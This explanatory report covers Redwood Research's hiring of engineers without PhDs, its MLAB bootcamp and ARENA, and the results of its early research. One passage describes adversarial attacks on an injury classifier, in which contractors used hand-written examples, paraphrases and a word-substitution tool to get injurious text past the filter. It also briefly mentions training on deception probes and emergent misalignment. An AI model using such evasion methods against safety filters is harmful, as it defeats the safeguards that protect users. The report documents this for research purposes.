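# Redwood Research's case for hiring software engineers without PhDs for empirical alignment research

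## What did Redwood say about hiring engineers, and why?

Redwood Research is a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, California. It started work in 2021 and spent its first two years hiring and training strong programmers to do alignment research. Many of them had no PhD or publications in machine learning. Some other laboratories required a PhD or equivalent for the title of research scientist.

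Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. Some of it is theoretical. Researchers devise training methods on paper and argue about whether those would still work on a very capable system. Empirical alignment research means training and testing real models. Redwood's leaders called this "applied" research in 2021, by which they meant finding out how to make the theorists' ideas work in practice. In adversarial training, for example, researchers search for inputs on which a model fails, train the model on those inputs, and search again.

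Laboratories that do empirical alignment research usually employ research engineers, who mainly build and run experiments, and research scientists, whom they expect to propose and lead research. These titles can mislead, because laboratories differ in how far engineers also choose the experiments. *AI safety technical research career review*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in July 2023, used a more practical division between research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set direction, and contributors, who carry out the research. In empirical work, many contributors are software engineers. Redwood's case for engineers depends more on this division than on job titles. Research direction here means deciding which questions to study, which experiments to run and when to stop.

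### Redwood in October 2021

In the week of 5 October 2021, Redwood's chief executive Nate Thomas, chief technology officer Buck Shlegeris, and chief operating officer Bill Zito, who was also a software engineer, held an open question-and-answer session, or AMA ("ask me anything"), on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum serves a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (Buck, 2021), which Shlegeris posted under his first name, described an organisation of ten people that wanted to grow into a laboratory doing a lot of alignment work that would not have happened elsewhere.

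Thomas sat on the board with Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Christiano had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI and by then ran the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and Redwood's main backer in these years. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood for general support, totalling $9,420,000. Redwood had ten employees and enough money to hire more.

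Buck Shlegeris, who was in charge of Redwood's technical work, had no doctorate. Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*, a staff biography, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit known mainly for theory. Nate Thomas, the chief executive, has a PhD in physics, and Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* mentions published work on condensed matter, quantum gravity and machine learning for predicting the structure of biological molecules.

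### What they said about qualifications

Nobody in the AMA asked Shlegeris or Thomas whether a PhD was necessary, and neither said it was unnecessary. Readers have to infer their position from the people Redwood hired and from what its leaders said on related subjects.

Redwood came closest to addressing whether its research required a PhD in an exchange about research leadership. Jack R, a forum user who co-signed a Redwood job advertisement seven weeks later, asked how important it was for people with a lot of previous success in machine learning to lead the projects. Buck Shlegeris replied that it depended on the kind of research, and that much of what Redwood wanted to do was not "super bottlenecked on having the top ML researchers". He did not say whether a project needed somebody with ordinary research training, which is what a PhD usually certifies.

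The advertisements add little. In November 2021 Jack R and billzito (2021), in *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles*, listed five openings in order of how much they wanted applications. "Research and Engineering Staff" came second, after a generalist post and ahead of three jobs at Constellation, the shared office that Redwood ran for similar organisations. They gave no requirements for the technical posts, so the lack of a PhD requirement means little. In April 2022 Jessica W and billzito (2022), in *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles (Operations and Technical)*, mainly sought operations staff and mentioned technical roles in one line, without mentioning degrees. Redwood Research now looks for technical applicants with experience in both machine learning and software engineering, and its general criteria still don't include a degree.

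Shlegeris spoke most directly about hiring in June 2022, when Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Taking pleasure in being wrong*. He said he now thought machine learning was "mostly an execution problem", and had therefore come to think it easier to get value from "less experienced people, as long as those people are very good at programming". This is as close as either leader came to stating a hiring policy, though being less experienced is not the same as lacking a PhD, even if the two overlap heavily. Redwood had by then been running experiments for most of a year, so the interview shows what Shlegeris had concluded from that work and should not be taken as the reasoning behind the first hires in 2021.

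### Why engineers

In the AMA, someone asked what it would take for alignment to employ a thousand researchers and engineers. Thomas answered that the field might be short of tractable projects, institutions where people could work on them, and the people themselves.

Thomas was fairly confident that useful projects remained to be done. In the AMA, he guessed that researchers had done less than half of the alignment work already possible with the AI systems of 2021, and that ten or more undone projects might be as helpful as the best-known papers on training models from human preferences. He rejected, without much certainty, the view that alignment work had to wait for more capable models.

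Institutions looked scarcer. Thomas estimated that roughly 100 people were doing alignment research out of concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He then divided the thousand people he had imagined among types of employer. He called the exercise wild speculation and rounded the current figures heavily.

| Where people work | Thomas's guess for 2021 | A "good and achievable" thousand |
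|---|---|---|
| Alignment-focused organisations | 30 | 500 |
| Industry laboratories | 30 | 300 |
| Academia | 30 | 100 |
| Independent | 10 | 50 |
| Government | 0 | 50 |

Half of the thousand would work at places like Redwood, which had seemed to Thomas better able to stay focused on the problems that mattered and more willing to add staff. But he guessed that only 30 to 100 more people would start working on alignment if the right institutions existed, and even 100 would only double the field. The rest had to come from a growing pool of candidates, and Thomas looked to university groups and spreading concern about AI to fill it. Asked about pay, Shlegeris said Redwood wanted competitive salaries so that it could hire from outside effective altruism, because almost all the talent was outside it. Thomas did not know how many of the technical staff needed to care about existential risk, and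 wrote that it might be 10 per cent or 90. An organisation that wants to grow tenfold in a small field has a strong reason to ask which requirements it can drop, and requiring a PhD in machine learning excludes many candidates.

Whether Redwood could safely drop the PhD requirement depended on what its projects demanded. Redwood planned to collect ideas from alignment researchers across the field, hire researchers and engineers to execute them, and manage the work. Under this plan, much of the hardest thinking happens before a project reaches the staff. Buck Shlegeris said some of the remaining work was ordinary model tuning, such as getting a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) to classify text better. Some was reasoning about how a small present-day problem resembled the one that a far more capable system would pose. A lot was what he called random stuff,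 such as deciding how to give feedback to the labellers, the people paid to judge or write examples for the model.

Shlegeris usually compared Redwood's projects to "Learning to summarize from human feedback", a 2020 OpenAI paper. The OpenAI team showed labellers two summaries of the same text and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to predict those choices, then trained the summarising model to write text that the reward model scored highly. The methods already existed, and much of the work was in getting them to work together and getting consistent judgements from the labellers. Shlegeris thought that Redwood's projects needed much the same expertise and that its team had it. He added that Christiano, who had led the OpenAI research, was advising them.

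The comparison is good evidence that useful alignment research can consist largely of careful engineering, but weaker evidence about leadership. Christiano had led the summarisation team at a company with its own large models and plenty of experienced colleagues, whereas at Redwood he was a board member and adviser with another organisation to run. The comparison is also in some tension with what Shlegeris said elsewhere in the same thread. He expected most future research like the summarisation paper to come from industry, where people needed it for practical purposes. He thought Redwood might be especially useful for odder projects, such as getting imitative generalisation to work, a theoretical scheme for training models on questions whose answers people cannot check. Nobody had a recipe for that, so skill at projects like the summarisation paper might not carry over.

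### Could a programmer learn the rest?

The last step in the argument is that a good programmer can pick up whatever machine learning the job requires. Shlegeris described on Clearer Thinking how he changed his mind, and his account is the best evidence of why he believed this.

When he began studying deep learning seriously in 2017, it looked to him like a bag of tricks without principles, and the key skill seemed to be a strange intuition for how to adjust a network so that it would train. If that were right, someone from a software company would need a years-long apprenticeship before being of much use. By 2022 he thought the field was hard for other reasons. Experiments are slow, the computers are expensive to rent, and the software is built more for speed than for ease of use. Worst of all, when a change to a network makes no improvement, the researcher often cannot tell whether the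 idea was bad or the code was wrong.

A researcher with good intuition might guess which hyperparameters to use (the settings, such as learning rate, that are fixed before training). But one can also measure how quickly the weights in each layer of the network are changing and infer from that what to alter. This measurement isn't intellectually difficult, but the code for it is a nuisance to write, has to run fast, and is hard to test before the model has trained. Shlegeris thought most of his problems would go away if he could carry out all the fairly obvious ideas of this sort. He found the ideas in recent papers sensible and not especially hard to think of, and guessed that one in ten equally good-sounding ideas would actually work, so a team that can try ten quickly does well.

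He also thought there was little basic knowledge to learn. He estimated that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took about 150 lines of code and was much easier to write than to train. So he advised learners to build the components, check them against the public version, and practice small programming tasks until they were fast. Redwood taught in a similar way at MLAB, the bootcamp it ran in January and August 2022.

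Shlegeris's claim that the hard part of machine learning is engineering needs two qualifications. First, earlier in the same interview he had used it to illustrate his habit of taking a new idea, exaggerating it as far as it will go, and seeing where it breaks. He had settled on this one that week, and he granted that he knew less machine learning than serious practitioners, who would only partly agree with him. Second, and Greenberg did not press him on this, if nine out of ten plausible ideas fail, speed helps, but so does any ability to predict which nine to skip, and that ability looks a lot like the intuition he had treated as less important.

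Shlegeris was more modest in an October 2021 AMA, when a questioner asked how a software engineer with little or no exposure to machine learning could join Redwood's technical staff. He answered that infrastructure would probably be easier to get good at than machine learning, and he assumed the questioner was aiming for infrastructure work. For that he wanted people who were "really productive and competent at engineering various web systems quickly". He said some hobbyists with a lot of Python and web programming experience already qualified. He advised others to take a job that used those skills, perhaps as a generalist backend engineer at a start-up, ideally one that used machine learning, and to take on more responsibility whenever they could.

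Redwood presumably prioritized web systems because its project at the time relied on paying people to find inputs that would trick a language model, and someone had to build the tools they worked with. The route that Shlegeris offered to a complete newcomer in 2021 therefore led to a supporting role. He did not extend the point to machine learning work in general until the 2022 interview.

Others gave similar advice. In *AI safety needs great engineers* (November 2021), Andy Jones, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, named Redwood among the groups that wanted engineers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* said that strong software engineers could apply for contributor roles in empirical research "right now", even without a background in machine learning, though one would help. For people who hoped to become research leads, it suggested a PhD from a top-ten machine learning programme.

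### A use for many hands

Shlegeris also had a reason for building up practical staff that did not depend on any one project succeeding. He said on Clearer Thinking that, just before deploying extremely powerful systems, people would still need a lot of interpretability (research into what a neural network's internal computations are doing) and red teaming (deliberately searching for cases where a model behaves badly). Theory ought to be finished by then. The practical skills take time to build at scale, so he wanted people to practise them early, as in a fire drill. Philanthropists had tens of billions of dollars for reducing the risk from AI, which he thought was enough to pay for a great many people.

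Greenberg pointed out that the same reasoning could favor theory, because if theory has to be done early, it is the urgent part. Shlegeris agreed that people should do both, and said Redwood had chosen the practical side mostly because it suited the team. This is a somewhat circular argument for hiring engineers, since engineering naturally suits a team of engineers.

In the AMA, Shlegeris counted as part of Redwood's value the research capacity it built for other organizations, which might poach its employees. He hoped that when a large laboratory began using an alignment technique in earnest, it could hire people who had already made the technique work on a small scale.

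### Qualifications at the time

Buck Shlegeris thought Redwood needed research skills as well as engineering. Asked about the biggest obstacles of the next five years, he first named the difficulty of hiring people who were good at some combination of leading machine learning projects, executing them, and reasoning about how applied research could best attack alignment. He also worried that theory was too undeveloped to supply enough compelling projects, and that the organisation would become hard to coordinate as it grew. He said the founders of a similar organisation would need, among other things, to be able to lead relevant research, which he thought required knowing about both alignment and how to run machine learning research.

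The existing team also had research experience. Daniel Ziegler had worked on GPT-3 and several alignment projects at OpenAI, and Shlegeris named him and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen as the staff with the most relevant experience. He wrote that many of the others had research backgrounds, some of which included published machine learning papers. He accepted that certain kinds of research would be hard for Redwood because it lacked the expertise. He was not worried that machine learning researchers would ignore work by people without strong records, since in his experience they judged research on its merits.

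Thomas acknowledged that an organisation following his strategy, keeping to itself and concentrating on alignment, might lose contact with the best machine learning researchers and do worse research as a result. He therefore thought industry laboratories were also a reasonable bet, with less chance of either a bad failure or an outstanding success.

When another forum user asked Redwood to imagine that it had wasted hundreds of person-years by 2027, Shlegeris suggested several possible reasons. Redwood might have organised its projects incompetently, failed to hire some essential kind of person, or picked projects that proved too hard. The projects might also have succeeded but been useless because Redwood's leaders were confused about alignment. He considered this last possibility a big risk, and better programmers would not reduce it.

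### Claims that later evidence can test

"Engineers can do alignment research" covers several claims, and Redwood's leaders did not stand behind all of them equally.

Redwood believed that strong engineers without PhDs can do empirical alignment research. With a worthwhile question and someone competent to consult, they should be able to build and run the experiment and produce results that other researchers can use. Completed projects and the engineers' later careers would be evidence for this.

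Redwood's leaders never quite made the much stronger claim that engineers without PhDs could also direct the research. Shlegeris's answer about leadership relied on Christiano's advice, and Redwood planned to take ideas from researchers elsewhere. But an occasional adviser can't settle everything. When an experiment gives an unclear result, someone working there day to day has to decide whether to fix it, extend it or give up, and at Redwood that person would often be an engineer or a manager with a similar background. Redwood's choice of projects, and how soon it dropped the failing ones, would be evidence of how well these people could direct research.

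Thomas's figure of a thousand researchers also depends on an organisation being able to grow fast by hiring engineers. That might not be possible even if every engineer were excellent. If one research lead can keep five engineers usefully busy, twenty new engineers need four new leads, and Shlegeris had just listed people who could lead as the top shortage. Redwood could hire engineers faster than it could find leads, and some would then arrive before there was good work for them to do.

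## How did Redwood's bootcamps work, and where did participants go?

Redwood's case for engineers assumed that a strong programmer could learn the necessary machine learning fairly quickly. In November 2021, a month after the AMA, Redwood announced a course to teach this, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). Its partner was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Habryka and Buck (2021) said they planned to invite about 20 "technically talented effective altruists" for three weeks in January 2022. Shlegeris designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy.

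Shlegeris attended App Academy at 19. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026), he and Greenblatt discussed what he had liked about it. Many of his classmates were older people whose first careers had gone badly, such as a wedding photographer from Minnesota who needed a better income. They lived together on the office floor and programmed for most of the day, and someone was usually nearby to help with small technical problems. Shlegeris found he could work for many hours at a stretch this way, and wanted to reproduce it for machine learning. MLAB could copy the long hours and the help, but its participants were probably less desperate for work. About two thirds of the first group were students not yet free to take a job.

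### Who took part

The first round drew many more applicants than Redwood had places for, and 28 people attended. That count comes from *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022), which Shlegeris and his colleague Max Nadeau posted in May 2022. On the podcast Shlegeris recalled "40 participants or something", but the figure of 28 is more reliable because he and Nadeau published it less than four months after the first round ended. He may have been thinking of the second round, in August 2022, for which they expected about 40 places.

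Applicants filled in a form, took online tests and then talked to a member of staff. Shlegeris and Nadeau wanted people who were already strong programmers and comfortable with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, including eigenvalues and basic vector calculus. They did not require a degree, but they strongly favoured people who wanted to work on alignment or another part of effective altruism, which matters when judging the results.

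Redwood paid for participants' housing, food and travel, including travel from abroad, and in the first round it promised each person a desktop computer set up for machine learning. It also paid the teaching assistants, who had to know the material already or have a month free to study it beforehand. When a forum user asked whether someone with little machine learning experience could use that month to qualify, Nadeau replied that it was possible but unlikely, and that such a person would fit better as a participant.

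### What they built

Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, in addition to attending lectures and doing readings. Shlegeris and Nadeau did not expect everyone to finish the material and preferred that people understand it well. They summarised the first round roughly as follows.

| Stage | Main exercises |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Short tasks in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks |
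| Week 1 | A renderer, which draws a picture of a three-dimensional scene; ResNet, an image-recognition network; the algorithms that adjust a network's weights in training; a small copy of PyTorch itself |
| Week 2 | The language models BERT and GPT-2; further training of both on particular tasks; interpretability methods for GPT-2; training on several chips at once |
| Week 3 | Ways of splitting one large model across chips; reinforcement learning (training by reward), including on language models; more interpretability |
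| Week 4 (optional) | Final projects, and question sessions with alignment researchers |

The renderer is a good example of the work. Redwood Research offers its own curriculum on request, but ARENA, a later course that drew on MLAB, has published a version of the ray-tracing day. HDU CS Wiki's *三角形 (Triangles)* reproduces one of that day's exercises in Chinese. A ray is a straight line from the camera through one pixel of the picture. For this exercise, the learner has 15 to 20 minutes to write a function that takes many rays and one triangle and returns true for each ray that hits the triangle and false for each ray that misses.

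A ray from a camera at O in direction D consists of the points O + sD, where s is at least zero. A triangle with corners A, B and C consists of the points A + u(B − A) + v(C − A), where u and v are at least zero and add up to no more than one. Setting the two expressions equal gives three equations, one for each dimension, with three unknowns, s, u and v.

In the exercise's test case, the triangle's corners are (1, 0, −0.5), (1, −0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0.5). For a ray from (0, 0, 0) towards (1, 0, 0), the solution is s = 1, u = 1/3 and v = 1/3, so the ray hits. A ray towards (1, 0.5, −0.5) gives u = −2/3, so it misses. The test picture has 15 by 15 pixels, and the point of the exercise is to solve all 225 systems in one operation on a large array, without looping over the rays. Neural network code has to be written the same way to run fast.

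Most of these exercises had a right answer. For example, participants could check a rebuilt ResNet or BERT by loading a trained model's weights into it. Shlegeris preferred small tasks to reading papers or trying to reproduce whole ones, because the quicker feedback made people learn faster. The exercises were sensible preparation for running experiments, but they gave much less practice in research direction, where there is no correct version to compare with. Only the optional week of final projects left much room for that.

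Some participants were surprised that the main curriculum included so little alignment. An optional day covered eliciting latent knowledge, a problem from Christiano's Alignment Research Center about getting a model to report what it knows. Alignment researchers also came to answer questions. Otherwise the course was about machine learning. Shlegeris and Nadeau defended this by arguing that alignment research on real models takes basically the same skills as understanding the models in general, so people might as well study the models first and apply the knowledge later.

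They reported that participants rated the course highly. In the final survey, many said that the course was more useful, and building things more enjoyable, than they had expected. Several who had worried that their background was too weak or too strong still found the material valuable. These answers are good evidence that the teaching worked for a mixed group, but participants gave them at the end of an intense few weeks, before most had tried to get a job or run an experiment of their own.

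### Where participants went

Redwood hired three participants from the first round and three of its teaching assistants. It made an offer to a fourth participant, who took a job in effective altruism outside alignment. Only about nine of the 28 participants were free to start work, so four offers is a high proportion. Ryan Greenblatt, who had come to write curriculum material and teach, also stayed and became one of Redwood's main researchers. An employer who has watched people write code for three weeks probably has less need for a doctorate as evidence of ability, so MLAB was useful to Redwood as a long job interview as well as a course.

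The bootcamps were only partly meant to recruit for Redwood. Shlegeris said on the podcast that he had cared roughly equally about people who would do good safety research at Redwood, people who would do it elsewhere, and people who would do other valuable things. He put Beth Barnes in the last group. She leads METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and he thought she had found the course helpful. Shlegeris estimated that about 70 per cent of the purpose was to help people already quite interested in safety get jobs in it and do them better, rather than to spark interest among people unlikely to go into the field.

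Shlegeris, who ran MLAB, thought the course had gone pretty well. He said that many of the people who did it now work on AI safety, "Maybe the majority," but added that Redwood was obviously not the reason a lot of them do. His estimate was informal and from memory.

An invented example shows how much the objection matters. Suppose that 30 people attend a bootcamp and 18 of them work on AI safety three years later, a placement rate of 60 per cent. If 15 of those 18 would have done so without the bootcamp, it added three people to the field. If only five would have, it added 13. The placement rate is the same in both cases, but the counterfactual effect is more than four times as large in the second.

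To measure MLAB's effect on participants' careers, one would have to know what similar people did without the course. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a natural comparison. If half of them also went into AI safety, about half of the participants would probably have done so anyway. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because Redwood encouraged people it had turned down for the first round to apply for the second, and others may have found different training. Shlegeris's estimate includes no such comparison. Redwood had also chosen people who already wanted to work on alignment, so one would expect many of them to end up doing so.

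A placement rate can also understate how useful a course was. Someone who would have joined the field anyway, but joined a year sooner or became a much better programmer because of the course, adds nothing to the three or the 13 in the example. According to Shlegeris, MLAB was mainly meant to help such people.

Shlegeris's best anecdote is about a young quantitative trader who arrived with little previous contact with the AI safety community. The trader told him he was very unlikely to move into safety because he would have to give up a very high salary. Years later, Shlegeris ran into him and found that he was working on safety at an AI company. This is better evidence than a typical placement, because the trader had said beforehand that he didn't expect to switch. But much else changed in those years, including pay, and Shlegeris remarked that safety jobs at AI companies would have turned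 out to pay more than the trading job.

### REMIX

Redwood brought in another group in the winter of 2022–23, this time to do research. Thomas advertised the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX) as a research programme in Berkeley. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour part by part, and most questions in the field were still unanswered.

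Outside critics of Redwood wrote in 2023 that REMIX had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior staff, and that many of the projects had inadequate research mentorship and failed in ways Redwood could have predicted and avoided. They also questioned whether the programme had been worth running, since Redwood did not plan to continue this line of research for more than another six months. Their criticism of the mentorship relied on conversations with unnamed people, so it is hard to know how many projects it applied to. They did credit MLAB with relative success and good reviews. The critics showed Redwood a draft and thanked it for corrections, which makes simple factual errors less likely but does not mean that Redwood agreed.

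Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's later accounts of the period support the criticism more than they answer it. Greenblatt recalled that they were already much more pessimistic about interpretability before REMIX began. Shlegeris recalled that during a week's break in the programme, in about December 2022, he questioned whether mechanistic interpretability was worth so much of Redwood's effort and grew increasingly sceptical. Greenblatt blamed many of their mistakes in those years on poor judgement about how to direct research, including when to give up on something.

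The number of newcomers per researcher would alone have made mentorship difficult. By the critics' count, Redwood had 15 researchers at its peak, or 20 with interns. If all 15 had mentored, each would have had two or three newcomers, and several of the 15 were quite new to research. MLAB could manage a large group because a teaching assistant who knows the solution can help a stuck pair of programmers within minutes, whereas a mentor may not know how to fix a stalled research project.

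### What ARENA took from MLAB

Redwood has no plans to run MLAB again, but others have kept the course going. *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford* offered about ten people a two-week version, with the ray tracer on the first day and reinforcement learning on the last two. The main successor is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which now runs in London. O'Rourke and McDougall reported in *ARENA 2.0* on its second round, a six-week course in the summer of 2023. They based the curriculum on MLAB, on a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton and on feedback from their first round. Like Redwood, they relied on exercises and pair programming. They also included a final project, which several participants continued long after the course ended.

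ARENA has since added much more of the alignment content that some MLAB participants had felt was missing. *New ARENA material* introduced eight sets of exercises, each taking one or two days. In one, learners train linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to detect falsehood or deception. Another covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

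All 16 of the 2023 participants who answered the question agreed they had gained practical skills for their ideal job, and 14 strongly agreed. Most also said they could not otherwise have learned the material on transformers and interpretability, or on training large models. People are not very good at knowing what they would have done instead, and O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged this difficulty, since other courses and online materials were available. Soon after the course ended, one participant had a job on an evaluations team at OpenAI and another had reached the final rounds of interviews for a research engineering post at DeepMind.

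ARENA ran its eighth round from 25 May to 26 June 2026, with 26 participants in person. They rated their enjoyment 8.8 out of 10 on average, and ten gave it full marks. The previous round, in January and February, had 29 participants and an average rating of 9.7. With groups this small, a few less happy people could account for much of the difference. The organisers judged that the eighth round had met all four of their aims, which were to find strong participants, teach them, connect them with people in AI safety and speed up their move into the field. Enjoyment is only loosely connected with the last of these aims.

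Eight participants in ARENA's fifth round, a five-week course, finished with confirmed offers of full-time work in technical AI safety, but ARENA noted that most of them already had their offers when they arrived. The offers were mainly for research scientist posts and doctoral places, even though ARENA had set out to train research engineers.

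## How did the hires and their research turn out?

Redwood had about six staff when it began its first alignment project in August 2021, and its leaders planned to double the technical staff every six months. They achieved the first doubling by January 2022 and came close to the second if interns are counted. The organisation then shrank for almost two years. Most of the figures below come from Shlegeris and Greenblatt, but the March 2023 count comes from outside critics.

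| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Six or seven |
| Mid-2022 | About 20, many of them interns or part-time |
| March 2023 | 10 researchers, including people on work trials |
| Late 2023 | Four full-time |
| Soon afterwards | Two (Shlegeris and Greenblatt) |
| Mid-2025 | 12 full-time |

At the planned rate, Redwood would have had about 1,500 technical staff by mid-2025. Shlegeris now calls the plan foolish. At the time, AI safety had plenty of money, talented people were arriving, and he expected Redwood to become better than others at managing a lot of research at once.

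### The injury classifier

Paul Christiano suggested Redwood's first project, which was to stop a language model that continued stories from ever describing an injury, without making its writing noticeably worse. Describing an injury stood in for something that a much more capable system must never do even once, such as deceiving its developers. *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, September 2021) listed a full-time technical team of six: Shlegeris, Nate Thomas, Daniel Ziegler, Seraphina Nix, Ben Weinstein-Raun and Adam Scherlis. They planned to build a filter for the story model's output and then train a single model that wrote safely without one, but they published results only for the filter.

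In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) described a story model that took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A second language model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the story model generated another. The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 examples labelled by paid contractors, about 10 per cent of which were injurious.

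The team then ran three rounds of adversarial training. In the first, contractors hand-wrote injurious examples that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still scored as safe. For the third, Redwood built an editing tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. The team retrained the classifier on the new examples after each round.

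Adversarial training about doubled the average time contractors needed to fool the classifier, from 20 to 44 minutes by hand and from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool. The 44-minute figure is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes, but the interval for the original classifier went no higher than 24 minutes.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. In a test set of 100,033 story continuations that nobody had written to fool the classifier, 2,447 were injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two. Both used a very strict threshold of about 0.2 per cent and rejected roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences, yet human judges thought the filtered writing about as good as the unfiltered. The low failure rate therefore came from the strict threshold, which the team could have set without adversarial training. The test could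 hardly have shown an improvement, because a classifier that misses two examples on average will miss none about one time in seven by chance.

### The correction

Redwood's first report of its results, in May 2022, made the project sound more successful than this. Several people objected, and Shlegeris found Holden Karnofsky's objections the most helpful. In September, Daniel Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the earlier post had been "too positive" and that the team had fallen well short of its aim. Thomas had since spent about 40 minutes using the editing tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of being injurious, low enough to let it through.

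Ziegler had several explanations. Redwood had told contractors to get the score as low as they could while keeping the example injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier got little training on obvious ones. The team had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could repeat the same tricks. He suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to spot signs of those tricks. The task was also badly chosen, because a model could fail by not understanding the story, whereas Redwood was worried about models capable enough to do harm deliberately. Shlegeris had noticed this problem in September 2021, less than two months into the project, but had not decided what to do about it.

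Most of these were mistakes of research direction. The engineering went better. The editing tool worked, and Shlegeris still thinks it was in some ways more advanced than the tools people use now. But the team also made mistakes in execution. An early version of the story model was trained almost entirely on stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider, because someone had taken the first files in alphabetical order. When asked its name, it answered "Alex" about 70 per cent of the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes the project for general readers.

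NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper in 2022, but Shlegeris said on the podcast that the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly" and had little influence. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, told him it had helped little, if at all, with that company's later work on classifiers that block dangerous requests. Shlegeris wished the team had assumed that its first paper would be bad and picked something it could finish in a month. Instead, all of Redwood's technical staff worked on the classifier at first, and the team grew for six months before shrinking to four people.

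The team then tried adversarial training on simpler tasks, with advice from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley. It stopped after several months of disappointing progress, though Steinhardt thought it should have been able to decide to stop after one or two. Some of the delay came from not knowing the literature, and at one point the team spent a few weeks stuck on what was essentially a known problem. This is the clearest example of a problem that more research training might have prevented.

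### Interpretability

In late 2021 Redwood's leaders thought the classifier project was going well, and they started a second line of research on interpretability. Shlegeris chose interpretability partly because he thought he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now thinks another skill was more important for the work.

The best-known result was a paper on indirect object identification. Given text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Rowan Wang and others at Redwood traced which parts of a small model, GPT-2, worked together to produce that answer. Shlegeris's contribution was to tell them to look for a larger mechanism of this kind than anyone had found before. The ICLR conference accepted the paper for 2023.

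Redwood's leaders thought more highly of causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour. A researcher replaces the internal activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant and measures how much of the model's original behaviour remains. When Redwood applied the method to existing explanations, the scores were unimpressive. This finding was useful, but it undermined the research programme they had been hiring people for. By the end of 2022 they had largely lost faith in the approach, and Shlegeris now thinks they should not have done interpretability at all.

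### Why people left

Some of the people at Redwood in 2022 had only come temporarily. Others left when its leaders lost interest in interpretability, and everyone doing adversarial training had gone by late 2023 because the work was not going very well. According to Shlegeris, many departures were somewhere between resignation and dismissal. He might tell people how they could try to make the job work, but add that he was not optimistic. A project in 2023 did not have enough useful work for everyone on it, so the staff and Redwood became less keen on each other. Later that year he and Greenblatt seriously considered closing the organisation and joining AI companies. Jobs at Redwood were not at all secure, and employees asked about this.

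The outside critics described the same period more harshly. They counted about ten departures by March 2023, including several rounds of layoffs, and reported burnout and dismissals with little warning, again based on conversations with unnamed people. They also said Redwood had let go some of its more experienced machine learning staff, which matters for the argument about engineers, but they gave no names or reasons. Thomas replied that trying to grow too fast had been Redwood's most important error. It had strained inexperienced managers, and he felt bad that some people had a worse time there than they expected. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both at Open Philanthropy, had warned him several times about growing too fast.

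### Three of the early researchers

Daniel Ziegler is a poor example of a programmer learning alignment research from scratch. He came from OpenAI, and the critics were almost certainly referring to him when they wrote that Redwood's most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years there. He was the first author of the classifier paper and wrote the correction to Redwood's account of it.

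Ryan Greenblatt arrived in about December 2021 to help teach MLAB. He first worked on theory, without using any models, and then on interpretability. He spent months trying to explain how small language models choose between "is" and "was", and found a mess of overlapping rules with no simple summary. Redwood never published most of this work, and he thinks he spent too long on infrastructure for it. He learned to direct research at Redwood, partly by doing it badly, and later became much more effective. He did most of the work on Redwood's main paper of 2023, and in 2024 he got most of the core results for another successful paper in about six weeks of focused work.

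Fabien Roger's move to Anthropic left Shlegeris and Greenblatt as the only researchers at Redwood. Shlegeris had hoped in 2021 that larger laboratories would hire people with practical alignment experience from Redwood, as Anthropic did with Roger. Redwood's programmes also supplied staff to ARC Evals, which became METR. In 2023, three ARC Evals employees and two people on work trials there had come through those programmes, more than from any other single source.

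### The argument about senior researchers

In March 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega published the critique already mentioned. The group included two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience. They blamed Redwood's lack of senior machine learning researchers for at least two disruptive changes of direction, each of which had led to people losing their jobs. They thought the classifier project's failure was unsurprising because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers resist barely visible changes, with limited success, and Redwood had set itself a harder problem.

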